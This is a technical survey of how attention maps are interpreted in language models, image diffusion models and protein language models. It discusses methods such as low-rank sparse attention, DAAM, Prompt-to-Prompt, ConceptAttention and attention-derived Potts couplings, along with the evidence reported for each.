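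Low-Rank Sparse Attention, a method from He and colleagues, learns new attention weights. It replaces the 12 heads in a layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small heads, of which only 64 are active at any position. Each small head reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back. In Llama-3.1-8B, some of the small heads help with addition. When the prompt is "36+62=", three of them bring information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

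Ideally, each small head would also have its own simple QK circuit. He and colleagues found that shrinking these circuits made the predictions much worse, so they kept them at full size and had groups of 64 small heads (128 in Llama) share one. Heads in a group attend to the same places and differ only in what they read and write, so it is doubtful that each can be understood separately. Most of the small heads were also never active. In an automated test, the small heads were about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties.

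Luger and colleagues point out a weakness of all three methods. Each feature writes in only one direction, so a job that involves many directions is split into many features. For example, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate features for copying by induction, each predicting a particular token such as "board". Jermyn and colleagues tried to put related features back together by grouping those that rely on the same heads. The group sizes varied smoothly from small to large, rather than clustering around a few typical sizes as they should have if attention had a few natural kinds of job.

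QK diagonalisation addresses the question of why a head attends where it does. Unlike QK attribution, it learns new features in pairs, and lets query feature $k$ interact only with key feature $k$:

$$\text{score}_{ij}=\sum_k a_k(i)\,b_k(j)$$

where $a_k(i)$ and $b_k(j)$ are the strengths of the pair at the two positions. If a few pairs reproduced a head's attention weights, a person could read the reasons for its attention from a short list.

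Jermyn et al. couldn't get this to work well with simple pairs, because matching the attention weights reasonably closely took too many active pairs to be useful. In almost every version they tried, about 1,000 pairs, all for induction, accounted for nearly all of the effect. The rest were inactive or cancelled one another out, and adding more pairs didn't reduce the error. The induction pairs were often readable, and some were fairly abstract, such as one that matched surnames. They suspected that attention weights don't break down into a reasonable number of such simple pairs, and began trying larger ones. The difficulty that He et al. had with small QK circuits is consistent with this.

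### Splitting the weights

Another approach is to split the model's weight matrices instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, wrote each matrix of a small four-layer language model as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

where $v_c$ is the one direction that a piece reads from its input and $u_c$ is what it writes. They trained the pieces so that only a few matter at any token and the model still works when the others are removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. In an attention layer, one piece can write to the queries or keys of every head at once, so the method doesn't assume that a job belongs to a single head.

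In one layer, a single head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others attend to it less strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this to one query piece and one key piece, whose combined effect on the attention scores is strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. But this piece is the largest of its kind and matters at 97% of tokens, so removing it might do a lot of damage whatever its job was. Removing only its interaction with the key piece is a better test, and this also destroyed the attention to recent tokens.

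The heads that attend to recent tokens read mostly different information from them. This may be why the model uses several, since each head can carry only a limited number of dimensions. The same query piece also works with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and newlines. With this pairing, one head attends to such tokens far back, while others attend to those only a few tokens away.

These jobs are spread over several heads, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't call them attention superposition. They reserve the term for layers that spread computations over a smaller number of heads, which they haven't shown here. The example also doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' requirement, because anyone can recognise the main previous-token head from its own attention map.

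*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction (2026)*, from August, also splits the query and key matrices into units. It checks that the units reproduce an attention pattern close to the original head's before interpreting them and testing them by ablation. That order is sensible because a readable unit explains little if the rebuilt head attends to different tokens. Haiku's line-width head would be a good test for any of these methods. Luger and colleagues expect a successful decomposition to divide that head into three units, for newlines, split words and years, that together reproduce its output.

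## Attention maps in image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use attention to connect words in a prompt with places in the picture. Researchers can map where a word receives attention and compare the map with the outline of the object the word names. Few attention maps of text allow such a direct check. But an outline shows only where an object is, so a map can match it without revealing why the model drew the object.

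### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time. In training, a program mixes each picture $x_0$ with noise $w$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,w$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises. The network receives the mixture, the step number and the picture's caption, and learns to predict $w$.

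Suppose one number in a picture is 0.5, its noise is 1 and $\alpha_t$ is 0.36. The mixture is $0.6\times0.5+0.8\times1=1.1$. If the network predicts 0.9 for the noise, the estimate of the original number is $(1.1-0.8\times0.9)/0.6$, or about 0.63. With $\alpha_t$ at 0.01, the same error in the predicted noise would give an estimate of about 1.5, three times the true value. Because estimates from very noisy pictures are poor, the model removes only part of the predicted noise and then predicts again, often a few dozen times.

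The prompt enters the image generator through cross-attention, which is attention from one kind of input to another. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token. Image positions then supply the queries, and the token vectors supply the keys and values. The weights below are invented.

| Position in the picture | monkey | with | hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Top of the head | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
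| Sky | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The map for "monkey" is the first column of weights. Only the rows sum to one, so the 0.3 in the sky may just mean that the other words did not fit the sky much better.

### Adding up the maps for one word

A model produces such a table for every head, layer and step. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined them for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), enlarges all the maps for word $k$ to the size of the picture and adds them:

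$$D_k(x,y)=\sum_{t,\ell,h}\tilde M_{t,\ell,h}(x,y,k)$$

Here $\tilde M$ is the enlarged map of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ at step $t$. The outline consists of the positions where $D_k$ is at least a chosen fraction of its maximum.

Saliency methods for language models are hard to apply to image generators. Gradient methods would need a backward pass for every pixel at every generation step, and methods that alter the input are hard to interpret because even small changes produce a very different picture.

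To score the maps, two people outlined the objects in 200 generated pictures. Half came from ordinary captions and half from captions with swapped nouns, which describe unlikely scenes. The score is the area that the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover together. If an object covers 100 squares, its map covers 120 and they share 80, the score is 80/140, or 57%.

DAAM scored 64.8% on ordinary scenes and 60.8% on unlikely ones for 80 common kinds of object, with the threshold at 0.4 of the maximum. Marking the whole picture as the object would have scored about 20%. Including more layers and steps improved the score.

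This is good evidence that the maps highlight the right parts of the picture, but weak evidence that they explain how the generator produced it. CLIPSeg, a separate network trained to outline objects in finished pictures, scored 78.6% and 74.6% on the same tests with no access to the generator's computation. A more accurate outline therefore isn't necessarily a more faithful explanation of that computation.

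Words such as "running" have no clear outline in an image, so Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the attention maps. Nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", while numerals and adverbs were nearer "fair". The researchers acknowledge that these ratings show the maps are plausible.

The maps may also help diagnose errors. Given "a giraffe and a zebra", the model often draws only one of the animals. In 1,000 prompts that named two objects, both appeared 52% of the time if the objects were of a similar kind and 61% of the time otherwise. When the maps for the two objects' words overlapped heavily, at most 36% of the pictures were correct, compared with more than 70% when they overlapped little. The overlap might cause the error or result from it, because if the picture contains only one animal, both words can match only that animal.

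### Keeping the map and changing the word

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, provided causal evidence by changing what the model computes. They used Imagen, a diffusion model from Google, and generated two pictures from the same starting noise, one for the original prompt and one for an edited prompt. At each step, they replaced the second picture's attention weights with those of the first but kept the values from the edited prompt:

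$$\text{output}=M_{\text{original}}\,V_{\text{edited}}$$

If a position gave 0.7 of its attention to "lemon" and 0.3 to "cake", it now receives 0.7 of the value for "pumpkin" and 0.3 of the new value for "cake".

Changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" in the prompt while keeping the original attention maps preserved the cake's shape and place, and turned the lemons in the background into pumpkins. With the same starting noise but without the original maps, the model produced a completely different cake. Keeping only the map for "butterfly" preserved the butterfly while its surroundings changed.

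So the maps affect the layout, and together with the starting noise they contain enough information to reproduce it. But the layout may not originate in them. The queries at each step come from the half-finished picture, which already reflects the noise, the earlier steps and the rest of the network, so copying the maps also copies their effects. The evidence consists of example pictures and doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

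The layout of an image forms early in the generation process. Hertz and colleagues found that they could keep the original attention maps for only the first part of the process and let the shapes adapt in later steps. When they changed "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt but kept the maps at every step, the model still drew a bicycle.

DAAM sums over steps, so it doesn't show this order. Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, kept the steps separate for 60 prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The maps moved most in the early steps and mainly sharpened later. The researchers warn that people may mistake such maps for proof of what caused the picture.

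### What the maps leave open about content

According to *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), the cross-attention map links words with regions, while the values supply the content. The cake example fits this division, but the bicycle example shows that it isn't strict, because a map for one object can override the word for another. The weights also affect how strongly a word influences the image. By scaling the weights for "snowy", Hertz and colleagues could put more or less snow on a mountain.

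Tang and colleagues also held the maps fixed and replaced only "rusty" in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". With "wooden", the shed became wooden as well, and with "metallic" it turned grey. The map for "rusty" had spread well beyond the shovel, which warned that the adjective could affect other parts of the image, but the fixed maps could not show how each new adjective would change the shed. The adjective might also have changed the vector for "shed" in the text encoder, before cross-attention began.

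Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) removed this complication in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*. They trained small image models on prompts such as "red square above blue circle". They gave each word a fixed random vector plus a code for its place in the prompt, so no word's vector could contain another word's meaning.

One head then attended to the relation word from the first step, before anything had appeared in the picture. For "above", its attention was strongest at the top of the picture and faded towards the bottom. The head marked the places where the first object should go, and a head in a later layer attended to "square" from those places. When the researchers fed the first head's output to the later head along with the position codes, the marked places attended to "square". Without that output, the later head's attention showed no clear pattern.

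Removing the first head's attention to relation words reduced correct placement from 67% to 33%. Removing the second head's attention to shape words reduced correct shapes from 90% to 76%. The first head's map shows how a word sets the layout, but an ablation was needed to establish that.

### Models that attend over text and image together

Stable Diffusion's early versions used a U-Net, a network that shrinks a picture to a coarse grid and enlarges it again. As Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, describe, Stable Diffusion 3 replaced it with a transformer. Some diffusion transformers, including the small ones just described, still have separate cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, another image generator, instead put the prompt's tokens and the patches of the picture into one attention operation:

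$$(o_x,\,o_p)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}q_x\\q_p\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}k_x\\k_p\end{pmatrix}^{\top}\right)\begin{pmatrix}v_x\\v_p\end{pmatrix}$$

where $x$ stands for the patches and $p$ for the prompt. Patches can attend to words, words to patches, and each kind to itself.

Attention maps are harder to get and to read in Flux than in a U-Net. In a U-Net, the words' vectors stay the same throughout, so one can compare any word with the picture's queries without changing the picture. In Flux, each layer updates the words' vectors using the patches. To get a map for "sky" when it isn't in the prompt, one would have to add it, which would change the picture. The maps are harder to read because, by the later layers, the vector at a word's position also contains information from the picture.

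### ConceptAttention

Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, let a user map concepts that aren't in the prompt. The user lists some words, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky", and the text encoder turns each into a concept vector. Flux then processes these vectors alongside the prompt, using the matrices it already has for text. The concepts attend to the patches and to one another:

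$$o_c=\text{softmax}\!\left(q_c\begin{pmatrix}k_x\\k_c\end{pmatrix}^{\top}\right)\begin{pmatrix}v_x\\v_c\end{pmatrix}$$

The patches and the prompt ignore the concepts, so the picture stays the same.

The method makes each map by comparing attention outputs rather than using the attention weights. It takes the dot product of each patch's output $o_x$ with each concept's output $o_c$, applies a softmax over the concepts for each patch, and averages the results over layers.

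Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They first added noise to the photographs so that Flux could process them as half-finished pictures. The table gives overlap scores in per cent. DINO is a vision model trained on unlabelled pictures.

| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one kind of object | PascalVOC, several kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
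| ConceptAttention, Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Attention weights, Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| DAAM, Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Attention weights, DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | Not tested |

The advantage is largest when a photograph contains several kinds of object and the method has to tell them apart.

Comparing the same concepts and patches by their values gave only about 30% on ImageNet-Segmentation, so neither weights nor values alone do as well as outputs. One reason may be that an output reflects both how much a head adds and where it attends. Another may be that a concept's attention weight is divided among patches, while several patches can have similar outputs. Suppose the concept "dog" attends mostly to the dog's face. Let the values be (1, 0) for patches of dog and (0, 1) for grass, so that the concept's output is (0.95, 0.05). The patches' outputs below are invented.

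| Patch | Weight from "dog" | Patch's own output | Dot product with the concept's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.80 | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.86 |
| Back | 0.15 | (0.85, 0.15) | 0.82 |
| Grass | 0.05 | (0.10, 0.90) | 0.14 |

A map made from the attention weights would leave out most of the dog. One made from the attention outputs includes its back, because the patches there have gathered information from the rest of the dog.

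Helbling and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and one of their results complicates it. When the concepts attended to the patches but not to one another, the score fell from 71.0% to 62.0%, only slightly above the 59.9% for weights. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the concepts' attention to one another, which the researchers suggest keeps their vectors distinct.

The scores show that Flux's internal vectors distinguish objects well. The scores can't identify which word in a prompt produced an object, because the concepts don't influence the picture and Flux didn't generate the photographs used in these tests.

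### Choosing heads instead of averaging all of them

Models with separate cross-attention layers allow a simpler improvement. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) averaged the maps from only the heads most relevant to the kind of object. To find these heads, they generated many pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared each head's queries with words for 34 concepts, and counted how often each concept received the most attention. They tested the top heads for animals on 100 pictures of single animals, using outlines from an automatic tool. The columns give the threshold as a share of the map's maximum, and the scores are in per cent.

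| Heads averaged | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 74.9 | 75.4 | 62.6 |
| 20 most relevant | 74.4 | 70.0 | 53.9 |
| 30 most relevant | 77.0 | 77.7 | 67.9 |
| 40 most relevant | 76.7 | 74.1 | 63.2 |
| 30 least relevant | 66.5 | 61.7 | 46.5 |

The relevant heads clearly outline animals better than the irrelevant ones. The evidence that using 30 heads is better than using all 128 is weaker. The gain at the best threshold is about two points, 20 heads did worse than DAAM throughout, and Park and colleagues chose the number 30 using the same pictures on which they report the result. They also chose heads by their attention, whereas the language-model method AT2 learned each head's weight from ablations.

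Selecting heads can also separate two meanings of one word. When prompted with "a mouse and other office objects", the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. For the word "mouse", the animal heads highlighted the animal and the electronics heads highlighted the device, while DAAM highlighted both. This suggests that both meanings were active, but testing whether each group of heads was responsible for its object would require disabling that group.

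### When a word carries its neighbours' meaning

All these maps label what the picture receives from each position in the prompt with the word at that position. But the text encoder's own attention layers have already mixed information between the words. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) points out that the encoder CLIP uses a causal mask, so in "a cat and a dog", the vector for "dog" may contain information about "cat", but not the reverse. *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) concludes that such mixing leads models to give one subject's attributes to another.

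In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) measured the mixing in Flux, whose main text encoder, T5, lets words draw on earlier and later words. They encoded a whole prompt, kept the vectors for one word or phrase, replaced all the others with meaningless padding and generated a picture. The vector for "pool" alone produced a pool table when the prompt was "a pool by a table" and a swimming pool when it was "a pool by a chair". A map for "pool" in the first prompt could outline the pool table perfectly without showing that "table" had changed the word's meaning.

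Most words in a prompt stay separate from each other. In "a green dog", for example, the vector for "dog" contained no visible green. Among 15,950 pairs of words or phrases, one affected the other's picture in about 11%. That figure is rough because another model labeled the pictures, and its labels matched people's only 81% of the time on a sample from this test.

Meaning can also be concentrated in part of a word. The encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. A map averaged over all three tokens would give "pe" and "an", which contribute little, as much weight as "lic".

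Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case when they replaced their random vectors with T5's. Blocking attention to the relation word after encoding had little effect, while blocking the second shape word cut correct placement by half. That word's vector also contained the relation. When the researchers subtracted the part for "lower left" from the vector for "square" and added a strong "lower right" instead, the objects moved accordingly. Someone reading the maps might conclude that the relation word was irrelevant, although the encoder had already used it.

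This arrangement was also fragile. With T5, adding "the" before the second object reduced correct placement from 81% to 50%, but with random vectors, correct placement stayed at about 85%. The problem may be less severe in larger models trained on ordinary pictures. In one such model, PixArt-Sigma, both the relation word and the object words carried information about position.

Kaplan and colleagues also collected 110 clear prompts that the model had misread. In 93% of them, the misread word's vector alone produced the wrong object. The researchers chose the prompts for this kind of mistake, so the figure doesn't apply to image errors in general. One prompt asked for a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station, and the model drew a zebra crossing. When the researchers encoded "standing zebra" separately and put its vectors into the full prompt, the model drew the animal.

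Across the prompts, this replacement reduced misreadings from 94% to 14% in one version of Flux and from 79% to 20% in another. A method that confined each object's attention to its own box reduced them only to 43% and 39%. Controlling where the model attended helped less than correcting the information it attended to. An attention map of the zebra crossing could match the stripes exactly, but it would not show that the words "bus station" had caused them.

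## Attention maps in protein models and the contacts they recover

Researchers can compare attention maps in protein models with laboratory measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and it folds into a shape that brings distant parts of the chain together. Laboratories have measured many of these shapes, and researchers can use each one to list the protein's contacts, which are pairs of positions within about 8 ångströms (0.8 billionths of a metre) of each other. Like an attention map, a table of contacts has a row and a column for every position.

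Positions that touch tend to mutate together, so protein sequences contain evidence of contacts. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 10 touches a negatively charged one at position 60. If a mutation makes position 10 negative, the two repel each other and the protein may fold badly, unless another mutation makes position 60 positive. Among the related proteins that survive, the charges at the two positions will usually be opposite. A model that learns to fill in hidden amino acids can use this pattern without being trained on measured shapes.

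### Potts models

Correlations alone are a poor guide to contacts. Suppose positions A and B agree in 90% of related proteins, as do B and C, and A affects C only through B. A and C then agree $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$ of the time without touching. A Potts model tries to separate direct from indirect effects by fitting all pairs at once. It gives a sequence $a_1,\dots,a_L$ the probability

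$$P(a_1,\dots,a_L)=\frac1Z\exp\left(\sum_i h_i(a_i)+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\right)$$

The single-site term $h_i$ describes which amino acids are common at position $i$. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is a table of how well each pair of amino acids goes together at positions $i$ and $j$. $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Strong couplings often indicate contacts, as *Toward Inferring Potts Models for Phylogenetically Correlated Sequence Data* explains.

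Researchers fit a separate Potts model to each protein family, a set of related sequences lined up so that matching positions share a column. Computing $Z$ requires summing over every possible sequence, so they usually train the model to predict each amino acid from all the others. This method, called pseudo-likelihood, resembles how BERT learns to fill in blanked-out words.

Contact prediction reduces each table $J_{ij}$ to one number, $F_{ij}$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Some positions have high scores with almost every other position, so a correction subtracts from $F_{ij}$ the product of the row total for $i$ and the column total for $j$, divided by the grand total. This is a little like excluding an attention sink before interpreting the rest of an attention map.

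### A Potts model made from attention

Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention*, built the couplings from attention heads:

$$J_{ij}(a,b)=\sum_h A^h_{ij}\,V_h(a,b),\qquad A^h=\text{softmax}(Q_hK_h^{\top})$$

Bhattacharya and colleagues use what they call factored attention. Each position has its own learned query and key, which don't depend on the amino acid it contains, whereas in ordinary attention they depend on the tokens. Each head therefore has one attention map for the whole protein family. The value matrix $V_h$ scores pairs of amino acids and is the same at every position. They also average each map with its transpose, so that the coupling between two positions is the same in both directions.

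Suppose position 10 gives 0.9 of its attention to position 60, which holds glutamate, a negatively charged amino acid. Let $V$ be 2 when glutamate is paired with lysine, which is positively charged, and −2 when it is paired with another glutamate. If we ignore the other positions, lysine at position 10 scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and glutamate scores −1.8, so the model gives lysine $e^{3.6}$, or about 37, times the probability of glutamate. A Potts model with couplings of 1.8 and −1.8 for these pairs would make the same prediction. *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model* (2023) shows that training one such layer to fill in single positions is equivalent to fitting a generalized Potts model by pseudo-likelihood.

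Factored attention needs fewer parameters than an ordinary Potts model because different pairs of positions can share a value matrix. For a protein of 400 positions, a Potts model has about 32 million couplings, while factored attention with 128 heads and 32 numbers in each query and key has about 3.3 million parameters. Researchers describe factored attention as a low-rank version of a Potts model because each head's score matrix $Q_hK_h^{\top}$ has a rank of at most 32, although the softmax can raise the rank of the attention weights.

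Bhattacharya and colleagues compared the methods on 748 protein families by their precision at $L$. For a protein of $L$ positions, this is the share of the $L$ highest-scoring pairs that are true contacts, excluding pairs fewer than six positions apart. The median was 0.47 for Potts models and 0.46 for factored attention with 256 heads. A single layer of ordinary attention, trained on the same families, did worse.

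They also trained value matrices on one family, froze them, and learned only the queries and keys for the other 747. Precision fell by more than 0.05 in only six families. This suggests that the value matrices contain general preferences, such as the attraction between opposite charges. But a table of 20 by 20 amino acids has only 400 entries, so mixtures of 256 fixed matrices can approximate a wide range of tables regardless of what the matrices contain. Freezing random value matrices instead would be a useful control.

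### Reading contacts straight from the weights

Caredda and Pagnani (2025), in *Direct coupling analysis and the attention mechanism*, predicted contacts from the average of the attention maps, ignoring the value matrices. Over nine families, this was about as accurate as using the full couplings. Factored attention uses the same value matrix for every pair of positions, so with one head, the size of a coupling is proportional to the attention weight. With several heads the relation is looser, because their values can differ in size or cancel. In language models, by contrast, a large attention weight often goes with a small contribution.

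Caredda and Pagnani's training runs produced somewhat different solutions, but a core of contacts appeared consistently. They combined about 20 runs to get stable predictions. They couldn't tell whether individual heads specialised in particular structures.

They also made a version that generates new sequences one amino acid at a time, using only couplings to earlier positions. To test it, they measured how much more often each pair of amino acids occurs together than their separate frequencies predict, then correlated these values between natural and generated sequences. The table shows five of the nine families. The effective number of sequences discounts near-duplicates, and the last column is for ArDCA, an established generator from *Efficient generative modeling of protein sequences using simple autoregressive models*.

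| Family | Effective sequences | Potts precision at $L$ | Attention precision at $L$ | Pair correlation, attention | Pair correlation, ArDCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response regulators | 59,290 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| Kunitz domain | 2,950 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| Double-stranded RNA-binding motif | 2,176 | 0.880 | 0.895 | 0.963 | 0.986 |
| Beta-lactamase | 1,559 | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.942 |
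| PDZ domain | 1,489 | 0.939 | 0.878 | 0.846 | 0.973 |

The attention models had about a fifth as many parameters as the Potts models. Their precision is far above the 0.46 that Bhattacharya and colleagues reported, partly because Caredda and Pagnani used a looser definition of contact. Caredda and Pagnani counted two positions as in contact if any of their heavier atoms came within 8 ångströms, whereas Bhattacharya and colleagues measured the distance between one particular carbon atom in each amino acid.

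The generated sequences reproduce the pair statistics of natural sequences well when the family is large, though ArDCA does better in all nine families. The training objective is close to matching these statistics, so a good match doesn't establish that the new proteins would fold or work.

### Contacts in a large protein model

Factored attention requires aligned sequences. Protein language models are ordinary transformers trained on millions of unaligned sequences from many families, and their attention depends on the input amino acids. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) reported that some attention heads in these models recover aspects of protein structure and function, although the models were trained only on sequences.

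Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, turned such maps into a contact predictor for ESM-1b, a model with 650 million parameters. They averaged each of its 660 attention maps with its transpose and applied the same correction as for Potts models. A logistic regression then combined the maps:

$$P(\text{contact between } i \text{ and } j)=\sigma\left(\beta_0+\sum_h\beta_h\,m^h_{ij}\right)$$

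where $m^h$ is the corrected map of head $h$ and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The fit penalises nonzero coefficients, so it ignores heads that don't help. ESM-1b itself stays unchanged.

They fitted the coefficients on 20 proteins with known structures and tested them on 14,842 others. The table shows the precision at $L$, in per cent, for pairs at least 24 positions apart in the chain. For comparison, if each amino acid in a protein of 200 touched four others, random guesses would be right about 2% of the time.

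| Method | Structures used | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Potts models, using ESM-1b's training sequences | None | 31.3 |
| Potts models, using larger, optimised alignments | None | 39.3 |
| ESM-1b, single best head | 20, to choose the head | 29.3 |
| ESM-1b, plain average of the ten best heads | 20, to choose the heads | 38.5 |
| ESM-1b, regression | 1 | 39.2 |
| ESM-1b, regression | 10 | 40.8 |
| ESM-1b, regression | 20 | 41.1 |
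| ESM-1b, regression fitted to Potts predictions | None | 39.9 |

A regression with so few examples can't have learned much about protein structure, so most of the information must already be in the attention maps. The last row shows that choosing and weighting the heads doesn't require measured structures. But one structure isn't always enough. When Rao and colleagues repeated the fit with different single proteins, the precision had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, compared with 0.3 points for sets of 20.

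The regression used 102 of the 660 heads. Some were useful only for contacts at a particular distance along the chain. One head had a large positive coefficient for nearby contacts and a large negative one for distant contacts, so high attention from it lowers the prediction for a distant contact. A plain average over all heads would lose this distinction, as averaging did for the two meanings of "mouse" in an image generator.

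Some apparent errors may also come from the list of contacts used to check the predictions. In one protein, which works as a pair of identical chains, ESM-1b correctly predicted contacts between the two chains. The test counted these predictions as wrong because the measured shape of a single chain doesn't include those contacts.

ESM-1b beat the better Potts models at predicting distant contacts on only 55% of proteins. Its advantage was clearer for proteins with few known relatives, where a Potts model has little data to learn from, presumably because ESM-1b also uses information from other families. It tolerated up to 64 extra amino acids in the middle of a sequence before its predictions got much worse, so its attention doesn't simply depend on fixed positions as factored attention does.

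These results show that the maps contain information about contacts, but not that ESM-1b uses those heads to predict amino acids. Contact precision did rise steadily as the model's predictions improved during training. A more direct test would be to disable the 102 heads and see whether predictions worsen more than when other heads are disabled.

Rao and colleagues also used ESM-1b to generate variants of each test protein by repeatedly hiding and refilling some of its amino acids. A Potts model fitted to these variants predicted distant contacts with an average precision of only 14.5%. So this way of generating sequences loses a good deal of the contact information in the attention maps.

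### What changes when an amino acid changes

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, tested the dependence between positions without using attention maps. They studied ESM-2, a successor to ESM-1b. They replaced each amino acid in a sequence with each of the 20 kinds in turn and recorded how the model's scores changed at every position:

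$$J^{\text{model}}_{ij}(a,b)=f_j(b\mid x_i\to a)-f_j(b\mid x)$$

Here $f_j(b\mid x)$ is the model's score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$, before the softmax. The result, called the categorical Jacobian, has the same form as the couplings of a Potts model. Applying the procedure to a Potts model returns that model's couplings.

On 1,431 proteins, the method was correct for 80% of the $L/2$ highest-scoring distant pairs, compared with 67% for a simpler statistical method that fits couplings to each family. A predictor trained on measured contacts reached 87%. These figures are higher than those in the last table partly because the test was easier, with fewer pairs per protein and only large families. The results are causal evidence that ESM-2's predictions at one position depend on the amino acids in contact with that position. Very small changes to the input had too little effect to reveal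 the contacts, so an ordinary gradient would have identified them poorly.

### Stored statistics or the physics of folding

ESMFold, a program built on ESM-2, predicts a protein's shape from a single sequence, without a set of related sequences for comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared three explanations for this ability. ESM-2 may have learned the physics of folding, it may store statistics for each whole protein family, or it may store statistics for pairs of short sequence patterns, called motifs, that may occur in many families.

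The first test covered 18 shortened proteins, which cells make by leaving out part of a gene's message. One is a version of myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, without two of its helices. ESMFold predicted almost the same shape for the remaining part as it has in the full protein, with an average deviation of 0.81 ångströms. This shape is physically unlikely because it exposes water-repelling amino acids that the missing helices would have covered. ESMFold appears to have matched the sequence to one it learned in training and reproduced the full protein's shape.

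AlphaFold2, which compares a sequence with its relatives, made the same kind of mistake, so the error isn't limited to language models. The predictions for the shortened proteins are probably wrong, but nobody has checked them directly, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measured shapes for these proteins.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that ESM-2 does better on proteins with many relatives in its training data, and they argue that a model that knew the physics wouldn't depend on this. But a model that had learned an approximation of the physics might also do better on familiar proteins, so the result is stronger evidence that ESM-2 lacks a full understanding of folding than that it knows no physics.

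To distinguish the two kinds of stored statistics, the researchers hid all of a sequence except two segments of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded protein. They then revealed more of the sequence and used a predictor trained on the model's attention maps to check whether the contact returned. For segments close together in the chain, revealing about 16 amino acids on the outer side of each segment restored half the contacts, while segments more than 100 places apart needed about 30. Revealing neighbours was roughly 2.5 to 3 times as effective as revealing the same number of amino acids at random.

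Contacts often returned suddenly as more of the sequence was revealed. In a starch-binding protein, ESM-2 missed the contact between two helices with 13 neighbouring residues visible on each side and recovered it completely with 14. The helices are centred at positions 225 and 421, and almost everything between them was still hidden. This fits a model that detects two motifs and uses a stored association between them. It is harder to explain as a simulation of folding, which should require the rest of the sequence.

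The revealed stretch might instead help ESM-2 recognise the whole protein, and Zhang and colleagues don't rule this out. In some cases the model also predicted contacts in parts that were still hidden, so it can recall more than the two segments. The experiment does show that ESM-2 can predict contacts without being given the full sequence.

Storage limits give a rougher argument for shared motifs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that storing full couplings for 20,000 protein families would take 261 billion numbers. Keeping only about four contacts per position reduces this to 4 billion, close to the 3 billion parameters beyond which ESM-2 improves little with size. The match may be a coincidence, since a parameter needn't store exactly one coupling, but a model that reuses motifs across families would need less storage.

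Researchers dispute whether such statistics amount to evolutionary knowledge. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* argues that predicting likely amino acids is different from working out how a set of proteins descended from one another. The contact results concern only the ability to predict likely amino acids.

The statistical patterns in proteins exist partly for physical reasons, so learning the statistics and learning the physics aren't entirely separate. A model that has seen many pairs of opposite charges in contact may learn that they generally go together, and could then apply this to an unfamiliar protein. The stronger claim is that it can work out how a whole chain would fold. One test would be to measure the shapes of proteins that contain familiar motifs in physically unstable arrangements, and see whether ESM-2 still predicts the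 familiar contacts.
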